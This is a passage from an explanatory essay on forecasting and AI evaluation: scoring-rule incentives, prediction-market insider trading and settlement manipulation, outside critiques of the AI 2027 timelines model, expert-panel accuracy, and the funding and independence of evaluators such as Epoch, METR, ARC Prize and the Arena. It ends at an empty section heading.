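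This reply raises a question about that tournament's results because the winning team used extremizing, which means moving a combined forecast closer to 0% or 100%. Extremizing can improve scores under the faulty rule even when it makes forecasts less accurate. In one of Sempere and Lawsen's examples, moving an honest 60% to 75% improves the score from 0.168 to 0.150, while under a proper rule it would worsen from 0.24 to 0.26. They think the overall effect was small, and the winning margin supports this view. Good Judgment reported that its superforecasters were 35% to 72% more accurate than any other team, far more than the 10% to 20% that the flaw might explain.

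### Easy questions, copied forecasts and withheld information

Even a proper scoring rule can reward forecasters for choosing the wrong questions. A forecaster who has an average Brier score of 0.09 and wants to keep it low should skip an event they know has a 30% chance, because their expected score on that question is 0.21. They should also skip every other event with a probability between 10% and 90%, even if they know the exact probability, although decision-makers often most need help with questions in that range.

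Scoring forecasters relative to the crowd can still reward them for skipping questions. If the crowd gives an event a 5% chance and one forecaster knows it won't happen, that forecaster can beat the crowd's Brier score by only 0.0025. Good forecasters usually beat it by 0.05 or more, so answering the question would lower their average.

Adding up relative scores instead of averaging them gives forecasters an incentive to answer every question, even those they haven't thought about. Suppose two people forecast 40% and 80%, and a newcomer copies the average, 60%. If the event happens, the newcomer's Brier score is 0.16, while the other two average 0.20 (lower is better). If it doesn't happen, the scores are 0.36 and 0.40. Either way, the newcomer beats the others' average score by 0.04 without knowing anything about the subject.

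Metaculus had a similar problem in 2021, according to Sempere and Lawsen, because its points system rewarded answering many questions. One of them, a top-50 forecaster on the site, thought that someone who only copied the crowd could reach the top 100 within a few months. At least one person in the top ten had done worse per question than the crowd. Sempere and Lawsen suggest requiring forecasters to answer every question, or giving them the crowd's forecast on any they skip.

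Competition also discourages forecasters from sharing what they know. The ten highest-ranked Metaculus forecasters had commented on between 0.7% and 60% of the questions they answered, most of them on fewer than one in six. Writing comments takes time, so a low rate doesn't prove that anyone was hiding information. But one top-ten forecaster said they had commented less after realising that not sharing was better for them, especially in tournaments with cash prizes.

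Organisers could pay forecasters partly for the accuracy of the crowd's forecast, so that they earn money by sharing information. Organisers would have to pay each person directly, because dividing a fixed prize would make forecasters rivals again. They therefore couldn't set the total cost in advance. Sempere and Lawsen acknowledge that the communities on both sites cooperated, and that misleading comments weren't an urgent problem.

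False information has moved a prediction market. In July 2017, an unknown outfit called Delphi Analytica released a poll showing the musician Kid Rock ahead of Senator Debbie Stabenow in Michigan's Senate race. On PredictIt, the price of a bet on Stabenow fell from 78 cents to as low as 63 before ending the day at 70. A political scientist who investigated thought the pollster mainly wanted to fool the press and only secondarily to make money.

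### Traders who know the outcome

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise, so people usually read a price of 70 cents as a 70% probability. Someone who believes the chance is 80% expects to make 10 cents on each contract bought at that price. There is no bonus for finishing first, so trading on an exaggerated probability costs money. A trader can make more money by learning the outcome before everyone else or by influencing the event to change its outcome.

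In December 2025, The Information reported that a few accounts on Polymarket, one of the largest prediction markets, had bet that OpenAI would release a new language model by 13 December. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, and four of the accounts made more than $13,000 between them. The bets raised suspicions that the accounts' owners worked at OpenAI or had a source there.

Those four winning bets don't prove that insiders placed them. A reporter who looks for suspicious bets after a release will mostly find winning ones, so it matters how many similar accounts bet on the wrong date and lost. Rumours can also give outsiders a good idea of when a release is coming.

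In February 2026, OpenAI fired an employee after an internal investigation found that they had used confidential information to trade on prediction markets. Tech Times' *OpenAI Fires Employee Over Alleged Polymarket Insider Trading* (2026), which relays a report by Wired, adds that the analytics firm Unusual Whales had flagged 77 suspicious positions in 60 accounts. The accounts included 13 new ones that bet over $309,000 in the hours before OpenAI unveiled its web browser. Luck is a less convincing explanation for that pattern, but OpenAI didn't disclose which trades its employee had made, so no public evidence connects the employee to any of these accounts or to the GPT-5.2 bets.

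US prosecutors have brought criminal charges over other trades on Polymarket. This is how the main cases stand:

| Trades | Reported profit | What is established |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 release date | Over $13,000 | The trades are public, but the traders' identities and sources are unknown |
| OpenAI employee | Undisclosed | OpenAI's own investigation found misuse of confidential information |
| Michele Spagnuolo, Google engineer | $1.2 million | Prosecutors charged him in May 2026, and he asked the court to dismiss the case |
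| Gannon Ken Van Dyke, US soldier | About $400,000 | Prosecutors charged him in April 2026, and he pleaded not guilty |

Spagnuolo allegedly used Google's internal data to bet on who would top its 2025 search rankings. According to WCBI's *Google employee charged with using confidential search data to make $1.2 million*, prosecutors say he first bet on the rapper Kendrick Lamar, then placed new bets when the data showed the singer D4vd ahead. Google said he had used a tool open to all employees, but that betting on the information seriously breached its policies. His lawyers asked the court in September to dismiss the charges. The title of Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026) summarises his defence.

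Van Dyke helped to plan a US raid and allegedly bet beforehand that Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, would fall from power. His trial was due to start on 7 December 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Soldier claims military bets on secrets is common, US says*. Part of the case depends on whether such bets count as "swaps", a kind of financial contract covered by US commodities law. Steptoe's *Are Geopolitical Event Contracts "Swaps"?* (2026) explains that the judge refused to dismiss the charges but left that question open.

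Insider trading can make a market's price more accurate, even though it may be illegal and unfair. If insiders buy a contract until its price rises from 20 cents to 90, and the event then happens, the squared error of the market's forecast is 0.01 instead of 0.64. Other traders may also notice the insiders' trades and copy them. KIOS's *DOJ charges Google staffer over Polymarket trades netting $1.2 million* (2026) reports that, before Google published its rankings, users of the chat service Discord were recommending the account that prosecutors attribute to Spagnuolo.

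The accuracy that insiders add to a prediction market has limits. Their profits come from the traders on the other side, who may stop trading if they keep losing. Inside information also tends to arrive late, when someone already knows the answer. Part of a market's excellent record on product launches may come from leaks, and that part won't carry over to questions nobody can answer yet, such as what AI systems will be able to do in five years.

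### Traders who change the outcome

A trader can also try to influence the outcome that decides a contract's payout. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) found strong signs of this in a Polymarket contract that pays $1 if Bitcoin ends a five-minute period at or above its starting price. A new contract opens every five minutes, day and night.

The suspected method is to buy contracts that pay if Bitcoin rises, then buy Bitcoin itself in the last few seconds to push up its price. A trader who paid 5 cents each for 20,000 contracts has risked $1,000 to win $20,000, and can easily afford a small loss on the Bitcoin. The push can be small because half of all five-minute price changes are smaller than 0.07%.

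Polymarket launched the contract on 12 February 2026. Dai and colleagues compared trading on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, before any such Bitcoin contracts existed and in the eight weeks after this launch. They found three changes in the last ten seconds before settlement:

- One-sided trading rose by about 50% relative to the earlier period.
- The increase was about four times as large when the contract was still close to even odds, where a small push could decide it.
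- About a tenth of the final price movement reversed within the next ten seconds, or about a quarter when the odds were close to even. No such reversal had occurred before.

The reversal suggests that a temporary push moved the price, since the effect of real news about Bitcoin should last. Together with the timing of the launch, these patterns are good evidence that some people were trading to influence the settlement.

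Dai and colleagues then picked out the tenth of periods, about 1,600, with the most unusual burst of trading at the end. Normally, a side with at least a 90% chance just before the close lost only 1% of the time, but it lost 34% of the time when one of these bursts went against it. This comparison does not establish manipulation, because a large enough wave of selling will overturn a close result whether the sellers are manipulators or people reacting to news.

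They consider hedging the most natural innocent explanation. A dealer who has sold the contracts might buy Bitcoin to protect against a loss. But dealers would normally buy gradually, and they have little to protect against when the result is nearly certain. The bursts came all at once at the end, and some overturned results that had looked nearly certain.

### Who made the money

Every Polymarket trade appears on a public blockchain, so Dai and colleagues could calculate each account's profit. They classified 821 of about 243,000 accounts as manipulators. These accounts made $8.2 million in periods the researchers considered suspicious and broke even the rest of the time. In those suspicious periods, ordinary traders lost $7.6 million and professional market makers lost $0.6 million.

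These figures are less certain than the evidence from Binance. Dai and colleagues identified the manipulators by their profits in the suspicious periods, so the group is bound to look successful and probably includes some lucky traders. The Binance records they used give the price, size and direction of each trade but not who made it, so the study can't show that any one person both held the contracts and pushed the price.

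A change in Polymarket's rules provided a useful test. The first version of the study appeared on 30 June 2026, and Bloomberg reported on it in July. On 7 August, Polymarket began settling the contract on an average price instead of the price at a single instant. From 14 August, the average covered the last 60 seconds, so a ten-second push moved the settlement price only a sixth as much. The unusual trading largely disappeared from Binance, and the remaining bursts no longer changed who won.

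Using the same method, Dai and colleagues identified 921 accounts that made $7.4 million during suspicious periods in the 79 days before the change. Those accounts made $8,000 in the 79 days after the new average took full effect. On its own, that drop could be regression to the mean, since accounts chosen for their luck would also stop winning. The disappearance of the unusual trading on Binance is harder to explain without manipulation.

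A longer contract also helps. Polymarket's fifteen-minute version settled the same way, but one-sided trading before its close rose by only about 7%, with no detectable reversal. Over fifteen minutes, ordinary trading has more time to move the price away from the dividing line, so a last-second push decides the result less often.

Earlier research suggested that markets tend to correct manipulation. In a model by Hanson and Oprea, traders who push a market's price away from the truth attract better-informed traders, who profit by correcting it. The effects of the historical attempts that Rhode and Strumpf documented also faded quickly. The partial recovery after the false Michigan poll fits this pattern.

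But that reasoning assumes that traders can't influence the event. If someone can, a well-informed trader who bets against them may lose. Traders could learn to expect manipulation and adjust their prices, but those prices would then reflect what they expect the manipulators to do rather than where Bitcoin would have gone without them.

### Markets that resolve on a benchmark

A similar problem affects markets for predicting which company has the best AI model. Some pay out based on which company ranks first on Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote on pairs of anonymous answers. In those markets, a price of 70 cents means a 70% chance of ranking first, even if every trader knows that the top-ranked model may not be the most capable.

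Every fault in the ranking therefore carries over to the forecast. If a company enters whichever private variant voters like most, traders should raise the price of its contract, even though its models may be no better in general.

Noise also affects the result. If two leading models truly differ by 5 points and have 3,000 votes each, the better one will have the higher score only about 71% of the time. Two models can also share first place under the Arena's rules, so the payout may depend on how the market breaks ties.

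Prediction markets on AI model performance give insiders two advantages. Employees who have seen their company's private test results may know how well a new model is likely to do before anyone else. Trading on that information would probably make the price more accurate. But employees may also be able to affect the outcome, by choosing which variant to release or by delaying the launch until after the market closes. This weakness in the markets' design is not evidence that anyone has exploited it.

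Polymarket's remedy for Bitcoin would only partly work here. Averaging a model's rank over several weeks would reduce the effect of noise and of a conveniently timed launch, but not of a variant that suits the voters, because that advantage lasts. Basing the payout on several unrelated tests would help more, provided they don't share the same faults.

If a prediction market's contracts settle on the Arena's rankings and those priced at 70 cents pay out 70% of the time, the market looks perfectly calibrated, but only as a forecast of those rankings. Testing whether its prices also predict which model is best requires another measure of the models.

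## AI 2027 and other forecasts of AI progress, checked by outsiders

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published AI 2027, a month-by-month story about the near future. In the story, an AI company builds a system in March 2027 that can take over its programmers' work, and far more powerful systems follow within the year. The group also published a quantitative model and its code to explain why it thought 2027 was plausible. Nobody could score such a forecast for years, so outsiders checked the reasoning.

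### How the model reached 2027

In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) estimated when a leading company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI agent that finishes coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. Under their definition, the company could also run 30 times as many of these agents as it has research engineers, using 5% of its computing power.

The simpler of their two methods extends METR's trend in time horizons, using the length of task that models complete 80% of the time. These are the main inputs:

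- The starting horizon is 15 minutes, METR's figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.
- The first doubling takes 4.5 months, with an 80% interval from 2.5 to 9 months.
- A superhuman coder needs a horizon of 10 years of working time according to Eli Lifland, or about 1.5 months according to Nikola Jurkovic.
- Lifland gave a 45% chance to exponential growth, 45% to faster growth and 10% to slower growth. Jurkovic's figures were 50%, 40% and 10%.
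- AI speeds up research along the way. By the time the superhuman coder arrives, algorithms improve 8.5 times as fast as they would without AI (Lifland) or 5.5 times as fast (Jurkovic).

The model adds about four months for making the system fast and cheap enough, and subtracts about one month because companies have better models than they release. It then draws values at random from the authors' ranges thousands of times to produce a spread of dates. Lifland's median was August 2027, with an 80% interval from October 2025 to 2039.

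In the faster-than-exponential case, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes $\tau$ and each later one takes $r$ times as long as the last, $n$ doublings take

$$T=\tau\,\frac{1-r^n}{1-r}$$

Going from 15 minutes to 10 working years takes about 16 doublings, and reaching 1.5 months takes about 10. The table shows how long this takes with a first doubling of 4.5 months, before any speed-up from AI:

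| Each doubling is shorter by | Time to reach 10 years | Time to reach 1.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (exponential) | 73 months | 45 months |
| 5% | 51 months | 36 months |
| 10% (the model's choice) | 37 months | 29 months |
| 15% | 28 months | 24 months |

The second method starts by estimating when AI systems will match the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks from METR. It then adds time for the gaps between those tasks and real work, such as handling large codebases. Lifland's median forecast by this method was December 2028.

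### The form of the curve

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal published a long critique of the model. It mainly criticized the faster-than-exponential curve, which reaches infinity on a fixed date. With the model's central values, infinitely many doublings take 45 months, so the time horizon becomes infinite around the start of 2029.

METR's data can't establish that growth has this form. titotal fitted two curves with three parameters each to METR's 11 data points, and both fitted closely. One predicted an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months. In *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, from December 2025, AI Futures Project agrees that many different lines fit the data and that the recent acceleration is not strong evidence for this kind of growth. It relies instead on two conceptual arguments.

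One argument is that an AI that outperforms people on tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon. If developers can build such a system with a finite amount of computing power, the time horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially. Lifland illustrates this with a programmer sped up 100 times, who could make 100 attempts at a task in the time a colleague makes one. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success and the programmer can recognise a success, there is an 87% chance that at least one attempt will work.

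The other argument is that long projects depend heavily on planning and noticing mistakes, skills that carry over from one project to the next, while short tasks depend more on specialised knowledge, which carries over less. Lifland therefore expects that going from 1,000-year tasks to 2,000-year tasks will take less progress than going from one-minute tasks to two-minute tasks. titotal doubted this, suspecting that an amateur with tutorials could do many week-long jobs, while a year-long job needs years of experience. Language models also have far more examples of short tasks to learn from.

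The argument from infinite horizons supports faster growth eventually, but the model also needs a starting point for it. In 45% of Lifland's original simulations, the faster growth began with the first doubling. He intuitively expected the effect to become substantial at horizons somewhere between weeks and months. He also estimated the relative difficulty of various doublings before calculating what those estimates implied. They put each doubling at about 7% easier than the last between horizons of hours and weeks, and about 30% easier between weeks and years. By those estimates, the model's 10% was too high at shorter horizons and too low at longer ones.

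The authors have become more confident in this kind of growth since the critique, and now say that 45% was too low. In April 2025, though, Lifland and Jurkovic wrote in a footnote that it was unclear whether AI would ever reach infinite horizons. The authors have also withdrawn an argument based on shrinking delays between training a model and releasing it, after titotal showed that shorter delays would make recent progress look faster than it was.

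### Starting from 15 nanoseconds

A Reddit user changed the starting horizon in the code from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The median date for a superhuman coder moved only to 2035, and the most likely date was still in 2026. titotal traced this to the faster-than-exponential curve, which reaches infinity at a date that depends on the first doubling time and the 10% reduction in each later one, but not on the starting horizon. Starting from 15 nanoseconds adds 36 doublings, which would take an extra 13 years on the exponential curve but only 8 months on the faster one.

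AI Futures Project replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time, because the ease of doubling depends on how capable the AI already is. This answers the nanosecond case well. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, and the doubling that starts at 15 minutes takes 4.5 months, then the first doubling from 15 nanoseconds would take about 16 years, and reaching 15 minutes would take about 160 years. But it also means that users can't safely change one input of the published model without changing others.

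titotal also criticised the model for treating both the 15 minutes and the 10% as exactly known. Lifland had added uncertainty about the 10% in an update in May 2025, and his median moved by only one month. The choice of a central value matters far more, as the table above shows.

### A bug worth nine months

titotal also ran the model backwards to see what it implied about the past. It implied that in 2022, algorithms had improved at about 0.6 times the speed they would have without AI. Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had sped up this work by 3% to 30% in the period from 2022 to 2024.

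The authors traced the problem to a coding mistake. In Lifland's central case, algorithmic progress speeds up from 1.1 to 8.5 times its rate without AI. He had meant only the part above 1 to grow exponentially, from 0.1 to 7.5, which gives a multiplier of 1.87 at the halfway point, but the code made the whole multiplier grow exponentially, which gives 3.06. The model attributes half of AI progress to algorithms and half to computing power, so overall progress at that point was about 2.0 times the 2024 rate instead of 1.4.

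Fixing the bug in the original model moved the median back by nine months and made the faster-than-exponential curve fit METR's past data much better. The AI Futures Project admits that this fit owes a lot to luck, because nobody had compared the model with past data before publication. The exponential version fitted the three earliest data points worse after the correction.

### A graph that did not come from the model

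The AI 2027 website showed a rising curve of time horizons alongside METR's results. titotal noticed that each doubling was 15% easier according to the curve's caption but 10% easier in the model, and Lifland confirmed that the model had not produced the curve. The authors later found that the curve didn't match its caption either, because their code had made each doubling of the logarithm of the time horizon 15% easier, instead of each doubling of the horizon itself.

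The published curve was at the edge of the range of simulations that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027, and it grew faster in 2025 than most of them. Scott Alexander, the blogger who helped write AI 2027, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, had posted new METR results that seemed to match the curve, though Kokotajlo had added that it was "way too early to call".

AI Futures Project apologised and added real simulations to the graph. It also argued that the mistake had understated its case, because the model's central path was lower than the plotted curve in 2025 and the new results would have looked even better next to it. That seems right about the direction of the error, but the posts still presented a curve that no version of the model had produced as a test of the forecast. AI Futures Project also concedes that the new results were evidence more about the speed of doubling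 than about the shape of the curve.

### What the published code made possible

Without the code, titotal could have objected to the curve but could not have found the speed-up bug, because the written description was too vague to show what Lifland had intended. Other readers ran their own versions. *The practical value of flawed models*, for instance, describes setting the chance of faster-than-exponential growth to about zero because the assumption looked suspicious. Another critic, Peter Johnson, suggested or inspired the changes in the May update. The project paid titotal and Johnson $500 each.

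These are Lifland's medians from successive versions of the time-horizon model:

| Version | Median | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | August 2027 | |
| May 2025 | February 2029 | Diminishing returns to research |
| May 2025 with the bug fixed | November 2029 | Smaller speed-up from AI |

The estimated chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. Lifland had first told titotal that the criticisms would not significantly move his overall median, but later amended his reply to say they might.

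The authors marked later corrections to the write-up with dates. Readers can compare it with *Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders*, a copy on the Alignment Forum that lacks those edits. At the end of 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced the model with its *AI Futures Model* (2025), which predicts the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old model did, largely because it predicts less help from AI before that point.

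Errors of this size aren't unusual in the field. An earlier model by Tom Davidson inspired much of AI 2027's. According to AI Futures Project, correcting some of its key parameters would move its median for transformative AI from around 2040 to around 2030. Such a large shift also supports titotal's view that nobody should put much trust in the dates these models produce.

### How much was the model and how much was judgement

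Publishing code lets outsiders check calculations, but most of the inputs to this model were guesses. The guesswork is clearest in the second method, for which Lifland, Jurkovic and professional forecasters from FutureSearch each estimated how long AI would need to cross six gaps between coding benchmarks and real work. Their central estimates add up to about 17 months for Jurkovic, 25 for Lifland and 62 for FutureSearch. The resulting median dates were 2027, 2028 and 2032.

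Even where the forecasters had data, they sometimes overrode it. Lifland and Jurkovic fitted an S-shaped curve to past RE-Bench scores and estimated from it that AI would match the best humans in 2026. titotal pointed out that the simulation used each forecaster's own range instead of this result. Lifland's range ran from September 2025 to January 2031. The forecasters replied that they had used the curve to inform those ranges and that adjusting a trend by judgement is reasonable. They clarified the text and dropped RE-Bench from the new model.

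titotal's broader complaint was that the graphs, code and lengthy appendices would make casual readers think the forecast was a rigorous extrapolation from data. The authors answer that their front page called the scenario a best guess "informed by" trends, wargames and other evidence, and compared predicting superhuman AI to predicting a world war. AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* similarly describes a straight line on a graph as a good place for a forecast to start. The timelines write-up had no such warning until December 2025, when the authors added that it "relies substantially on intuitive judgment". That supports titotal's reading of where the dates came from.

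The two sides disagree more about what to do with such a model. titotal would avoid acting on forecasts that lack strong theory or successful tests on past data, and recommends plans that work under extreme uncertainty. Lifland replies that people have to assume something about when powerful AI will arrive. Someone who enrols in law school, for example, assumes that a legal career will still be worthwhile. He also thinks it is hard to identify robust plans without at least rough probabilities. Both points are reasonable, and a reader could use the model to see which assumptions lead to 2027 without accepting its probabilities.

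The authors' overall forecasts were also later than the scenario's dates. Lifland's median was 2030 because he thought factors outside the models were more likely to cause delays. A footnote on the AI 2027 site, quoted in a comment on *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, calls the scenario "something like our mode", meaning the most likely outcome. The mode can be years before the median when a forecast has a long tail of late dates. In the May version of the time-horizon model, 2027 was the most likely year, but the median was February 2029.

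Even attentive readers could lose track of this distinction. Zvi, in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, wrote that Kokotajlo had moved his median from 2027 to 2028 because of events since publication. The project says his median was already 2028 when AI 2027 came out.

### The authors' grades for their own story

The AI Futures Project has since judged that progress in 2025 was about 65% of the pace predicted in AI 2027. It put the figure at "more like 75%" in a July 2026 note and at 70–90% in an August update.

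AI 2027 placed its fictional superhuman coder about 23 months after publication. If slower progress lengthened that interval proportionally, the coder would arrive in spring 2028 at 65% of the predicted pace, in late 2027 at 75% and in mid-2027 at 90%. Expressing progress as a percentage of the predicted pace can make a forecast look closer than it was. If a scenario predicts four doublings in a year, a 16-fold rise, and reality moves at 65% of that pace, the quantity doubles only 2.6 times. It rises about sixfold, to little more than a third of the predicted level.

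The grades are useful because the project committed itself to dates and numbers, then reported that reality had fallen short of them. It would not have led with 65% if it wanted only to look prescient. But people who grade their own forecasts also decide which predictions count, how to interpret vague ones and how to combine the results into one figure. The increase from 65% to as much as 90% does not show that progress sped up unless the authors scored the same kinds of prediction in the same way each time. Outside graders using a list of predictions fixed in advance would give a more reliable figure.

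Even a perfect grade for 2025 would say little about the part of the model that titotal attacked. With the model's central values and no help from AI, the two main curves stay close together for the first year:

| Time after the start | Exponential curve | Faster-than-exponential curve |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1 hour 35 minutes | 1 hour 55 minutes |
| 36 months | 64 hours | 5 working years |

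METR's measurements are too noisy to distinguish the curves at 12 months. The most dramatic events in AI 2027 also depend on AI speeding up AI research, which was expected to have only a small effect in 2025.

### How a changed threshold moves a date

A forecaster's median date can also move without any change in the expected rate of progress. Kokotajlo cut the time horizon he required for automating coding from three years to one. That removes about 1.6 doublings, which brings the date forward by about six months if horizons double every four months, or about eleven months if they double every seven months.

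Forecasters can have good reasons for such a change. Someone who sees AI systems doing more real work than their time horizons suggested should lower the threshold. But readers who see only the new median may think AI has progressed faster than the forecaster expected. To prevent this, forecasters can also publish the medians they get from the old threshold with the new data and from the new threshold with the old data.

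The original model was sensitive in the same way. On the exponential curve, Lifland's 10 years and Jurkovic's 1.5 months lead to dates more than two years apart, although both started from the same METR measurement. The 2025 replacement also changed the milestone from "superhuman coder" to "Automated Coder", which makes comparisons even harder because the two aren't exactly the same.

### An expert panel that expected too little

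The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, also surveys a panel of AI experts and superforecasters. The experts have tended to underestimate AI progress, whereas AI 2027 overestimated it. For example, their median forecast for 2026 scores on the hard tier of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competition programming problems, was 14%. The result was 33%.

Results should land above the median half the time, so a single one that does is not a failure. The size of the miss is more worrying, but judging it properly requires knowing the range each expert thought likely. An expert who answered 14% and gave a 20% chance to anything above 30% was not badly wrong. The institute's own warning that its experts underestimate progress on benchmarks is stronger evidence than this one miss.

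However, several forecasting errors in the same direction may have a single cause. One advance in training methods can raise scores on many benchmarks at once, and a slowdown the next year could make the same experts look too optimistic.

AI 2027 overestimated progress and the panel underestimated it, but the truth need not lie halfway between their long-range forecasts, because they were predicting different things. The panel gave a median forecast for a particular score, while AI 2027 described a fast scenario that its authors thought was less likely than not to happen by its stated dates.

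### Forecasts that resolve on a benchmark

The answer to a forecasting question about a benchmark score depends on the test as well as on AI progress. Suppose someone had asked in early 2026 whether any model would exceed 70% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath by October. Because of errors in the original version, even a perfect mathematician could not have scored that high. A forecaster who correctly predicted the rise in ability would still have been wrong about the score unless the question switched to the corrected version.

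A question asking whether GPT-6 Astra would exceed 80% on ARC-AGI-3 would have the same problem, because the choice of harness would determine the answer. Leaked solutions could also make a forecaster who expected rapid progress look right for the wrong reason. Question writers can prevent some disputes by naming the version, harness, budget and organisation whose result counts, but those details don't fix a test that measures the wrong thing.

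Faults in a benchmark matter less when a forecast uses it only as a starting point. METR's later correction lowered recent models' horizons by at most 20%, and cutting AI 2027's starting horizon by that much would delay the exponential forecast by only about six weeks. If every horizon were too high by a factor of 2.3 and the threshold stayed the same, the delay would be about five months. The authors' choice of threshold or curve affects the forecast much more than that.

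### Why near-term misses say little about 2050

In the Forecasting Research Institute's June 2026 update, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the experts' median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) was 2050. That date assumes AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert considered 80% likely. Combining the two figures gives a rough estimate of a 40% chance of AGI by 2050.

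The experts' misses on benchmarks are a reason to move that date only slightly earlier. The institute's definition requires AI to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, and competition programming tests very little of that. The date also depends on whether investment continues, whether governments restrict development and whether current methods run into limits, and a benchmark result from 2026 cannot settle any of these questions.

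An example with invented numbers shows how weak the evidence may be. Suppose an expert gives a 30% chance that AI will reach that level by 2040. Suppose also that a surprisingly high programming score in 2026 has a 60% chance of occurring if AI will reach that level by 2040, and a 40% chance if it won't. After seeing the high score, the expert should raise the 30% to about 39%. Repeated surprises would justify a larger change, but only to the extent that they were independent and less likely if AI won't reach that level by 2040.

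The same reasoning limits what AI 2027's shortfall can show. Progress at 65% of the scenario's pace is evidence against a superhuman coder arriving in March 2027, but it is compatible with arrival in 2028 or 2040. A long record of accurate one-year forecasts would show that a forecaster understands current trends, but only forecasts made many years ahead could show skill at predicting when those trends will end. Few forecasters have enough of those to separate skill from luck.

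## How to assess an organisation that publishes scores or forecasts

Few people who use a ranking or forecast can repeat the work behind it, so they have to decide how much to trust its publisher. In *The Trust Paradox*, Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) studied how computer scientists make that decision about leaderboards, the public rankings of AI models.

Sadeghi, then a master's student at the University of Waterloo, interviewed eight researchers for 30 to 45 minutes each. Three worked on language processing, two on human–computer interaction, two on systems and privacy, and one in another field. He found them through his department and through other participants, and analysed all the transcripts himself. The main findings were:

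- Seven of the eight chose models mainly on the recommendation of people they knew or followed.
- Five had known little or nothing about leaderboards before the study.
- All eight preferred rankings based on human votes, such as the Arena's, to fixed tests.
- Seven knew that developers can optimise for fixed tests, and five mentioned the manipulation of votes.
- Seven wanted leaderboards to show what each model costs to use.

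Sadeghi and colleagues recorded both distrust and use of leaderboards in six of their eight participants, and only three described using a leaderboard to narrow their choices. These counts don't fully support their conclusion that all eight distrusted leaderboards but kept using them as a rough guide. Participants who barely knew that leaderboards existed are unlikely to have kept using them, and at least one first saw a leaderboard during the study.

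Eight people from one university's network can't show how common any of this is, but the three who used rankings as a filter had a sensible method. If someone tries a leaderboard's top ten models on their own work, it does little harm if one of them ranks there because of private testing. Missing a good model in 15th place is worse, because the user never tries it and so never discovers the mistake.

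Some users have less choice about relying on published scores. All three language-processing researchers said the reviewers of their papers expect comparisons with the top-ranked models, while researchers in the other fields felt no such pressure. Investors and regulators often can't run their own trials, so they depend more on the publisher.

### Who pays, and who owns the test

Funding is usually the easiest thing to look up, but it is weak evidence about any particular score. A payment creates a motive to bias the results but doesn't show that anyone did. The funding details can help readers decide which results to check first.

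Epoch AI's *Our funding* lists about $50 million in donations since 2022, about $48 million of it from one grant-maker, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). The total excludes gifts under $70,000 and a donation from Schmidt Sciences whose size Epoch doesn't disclose. A donor that provides 96% of the listed money could have more influence over an institute's choice of projects than any company that pays for a single test.

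Epoch also works under contract for companies whose models it scores. It lists model evaluations for Google DeepMind and xAI, a small pilot for Anthropic, and several projects with OpenAI besides the original FrontierMath contract. It doesn't disclose the amounts and may omit contracts under $30,000, so outsiders can't calculate how much of its income comes from AI companies. Epoch holds some AI and semiconductor stocks, which would gain from a boom that its reports might encourage.

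Epoch AI lists a 2026 "FrontierMath Data Audit" among its projects with OpenAI. If the audit was part of the review behind the June revision, OpenAI had a role in correcting a benchmark whose problems it mostly owns. The corrections didn't favour OpenAI, but Epoch could clarify the company's role by publishing the audit's terms. Epoch promises in *What is Epoch* to keep ownership of its future benchmarks and offer all AI companies access on equal terms, which would remove the main problem with the first contract.

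METR has stricter funding rules. It relies on donations and a small contract with the European AI Office, has not accepted money from AI companies, and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones. It used to be more flexible. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that METR was open to gifts from individual employees who weren't senior decision-makers, as long as such gifts made up less than half of its funding.

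AI companies give METR large amounts of free model use, which it needs for evaluations and research. A company that disliked a report could withdraw this, so METR depends on the companies even without taking their money. Outsiders also have to rely on METR's own account of these relationships. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes a confidentiality policy that sorts information into six levels, from public to closely restricted, and covers funding and relationships with laboratories. METR needs a policy like this to get early access to models, but the policy makes its independence harder to verify.

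ARC Prize (2025) announced that five AI laboratories would sponsor the development of ARC-AGI-3, which it now uses to rank laboratories' models. It also offers some donors a place in advisory groups that contribute to the criteria for its next benchmarks. An adviser who knows what kind of puzzle is coming has an advantage even without seeing any of the games, although there is no public sign that a sponsor has used such an advantage. ARC Prize's *Contribute to Open AI Progress* shows that two board members, François Chollet and Mike Knoop, work at Ndea, their own AI company.

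The Arena has the most direct commercial interest, because it sells evaluations to the companies it ranks. Sacra's *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs*, an outside estimate, puts the Arena's annualised revenue at $100 million in June 2026, up from $30 million in 2025. LMArena (2026) attributed the demand partly to laboratories' need for "actionable feedback on how to improve their models". Even if the Arena doesn't favour paying customers in the ranking, they have a better chance of learning what voters like.

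The AI Futures Project and the Forecasting Research Institute are non-profits that depend on grants and donations, and both have a reputation to protect. The AI Futures Project graded AI 2027, which had made it famous, and the institute made the claim of parity on a benchmark that it runs.

Shared funders can make two evaluators less independent of each other than they look. Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund have each supported both Epoch and METR, which also worked together on a programming benchmark in 2025. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz has given to ARC Prize and invested in the Arena. If Epoch and METR agree that progress is fast, their agreement still draws on two sets of measurements, but a reader worried about funders' influence has reason not to treat it as two unrelated opinions.

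### What outsiders can check for themselves

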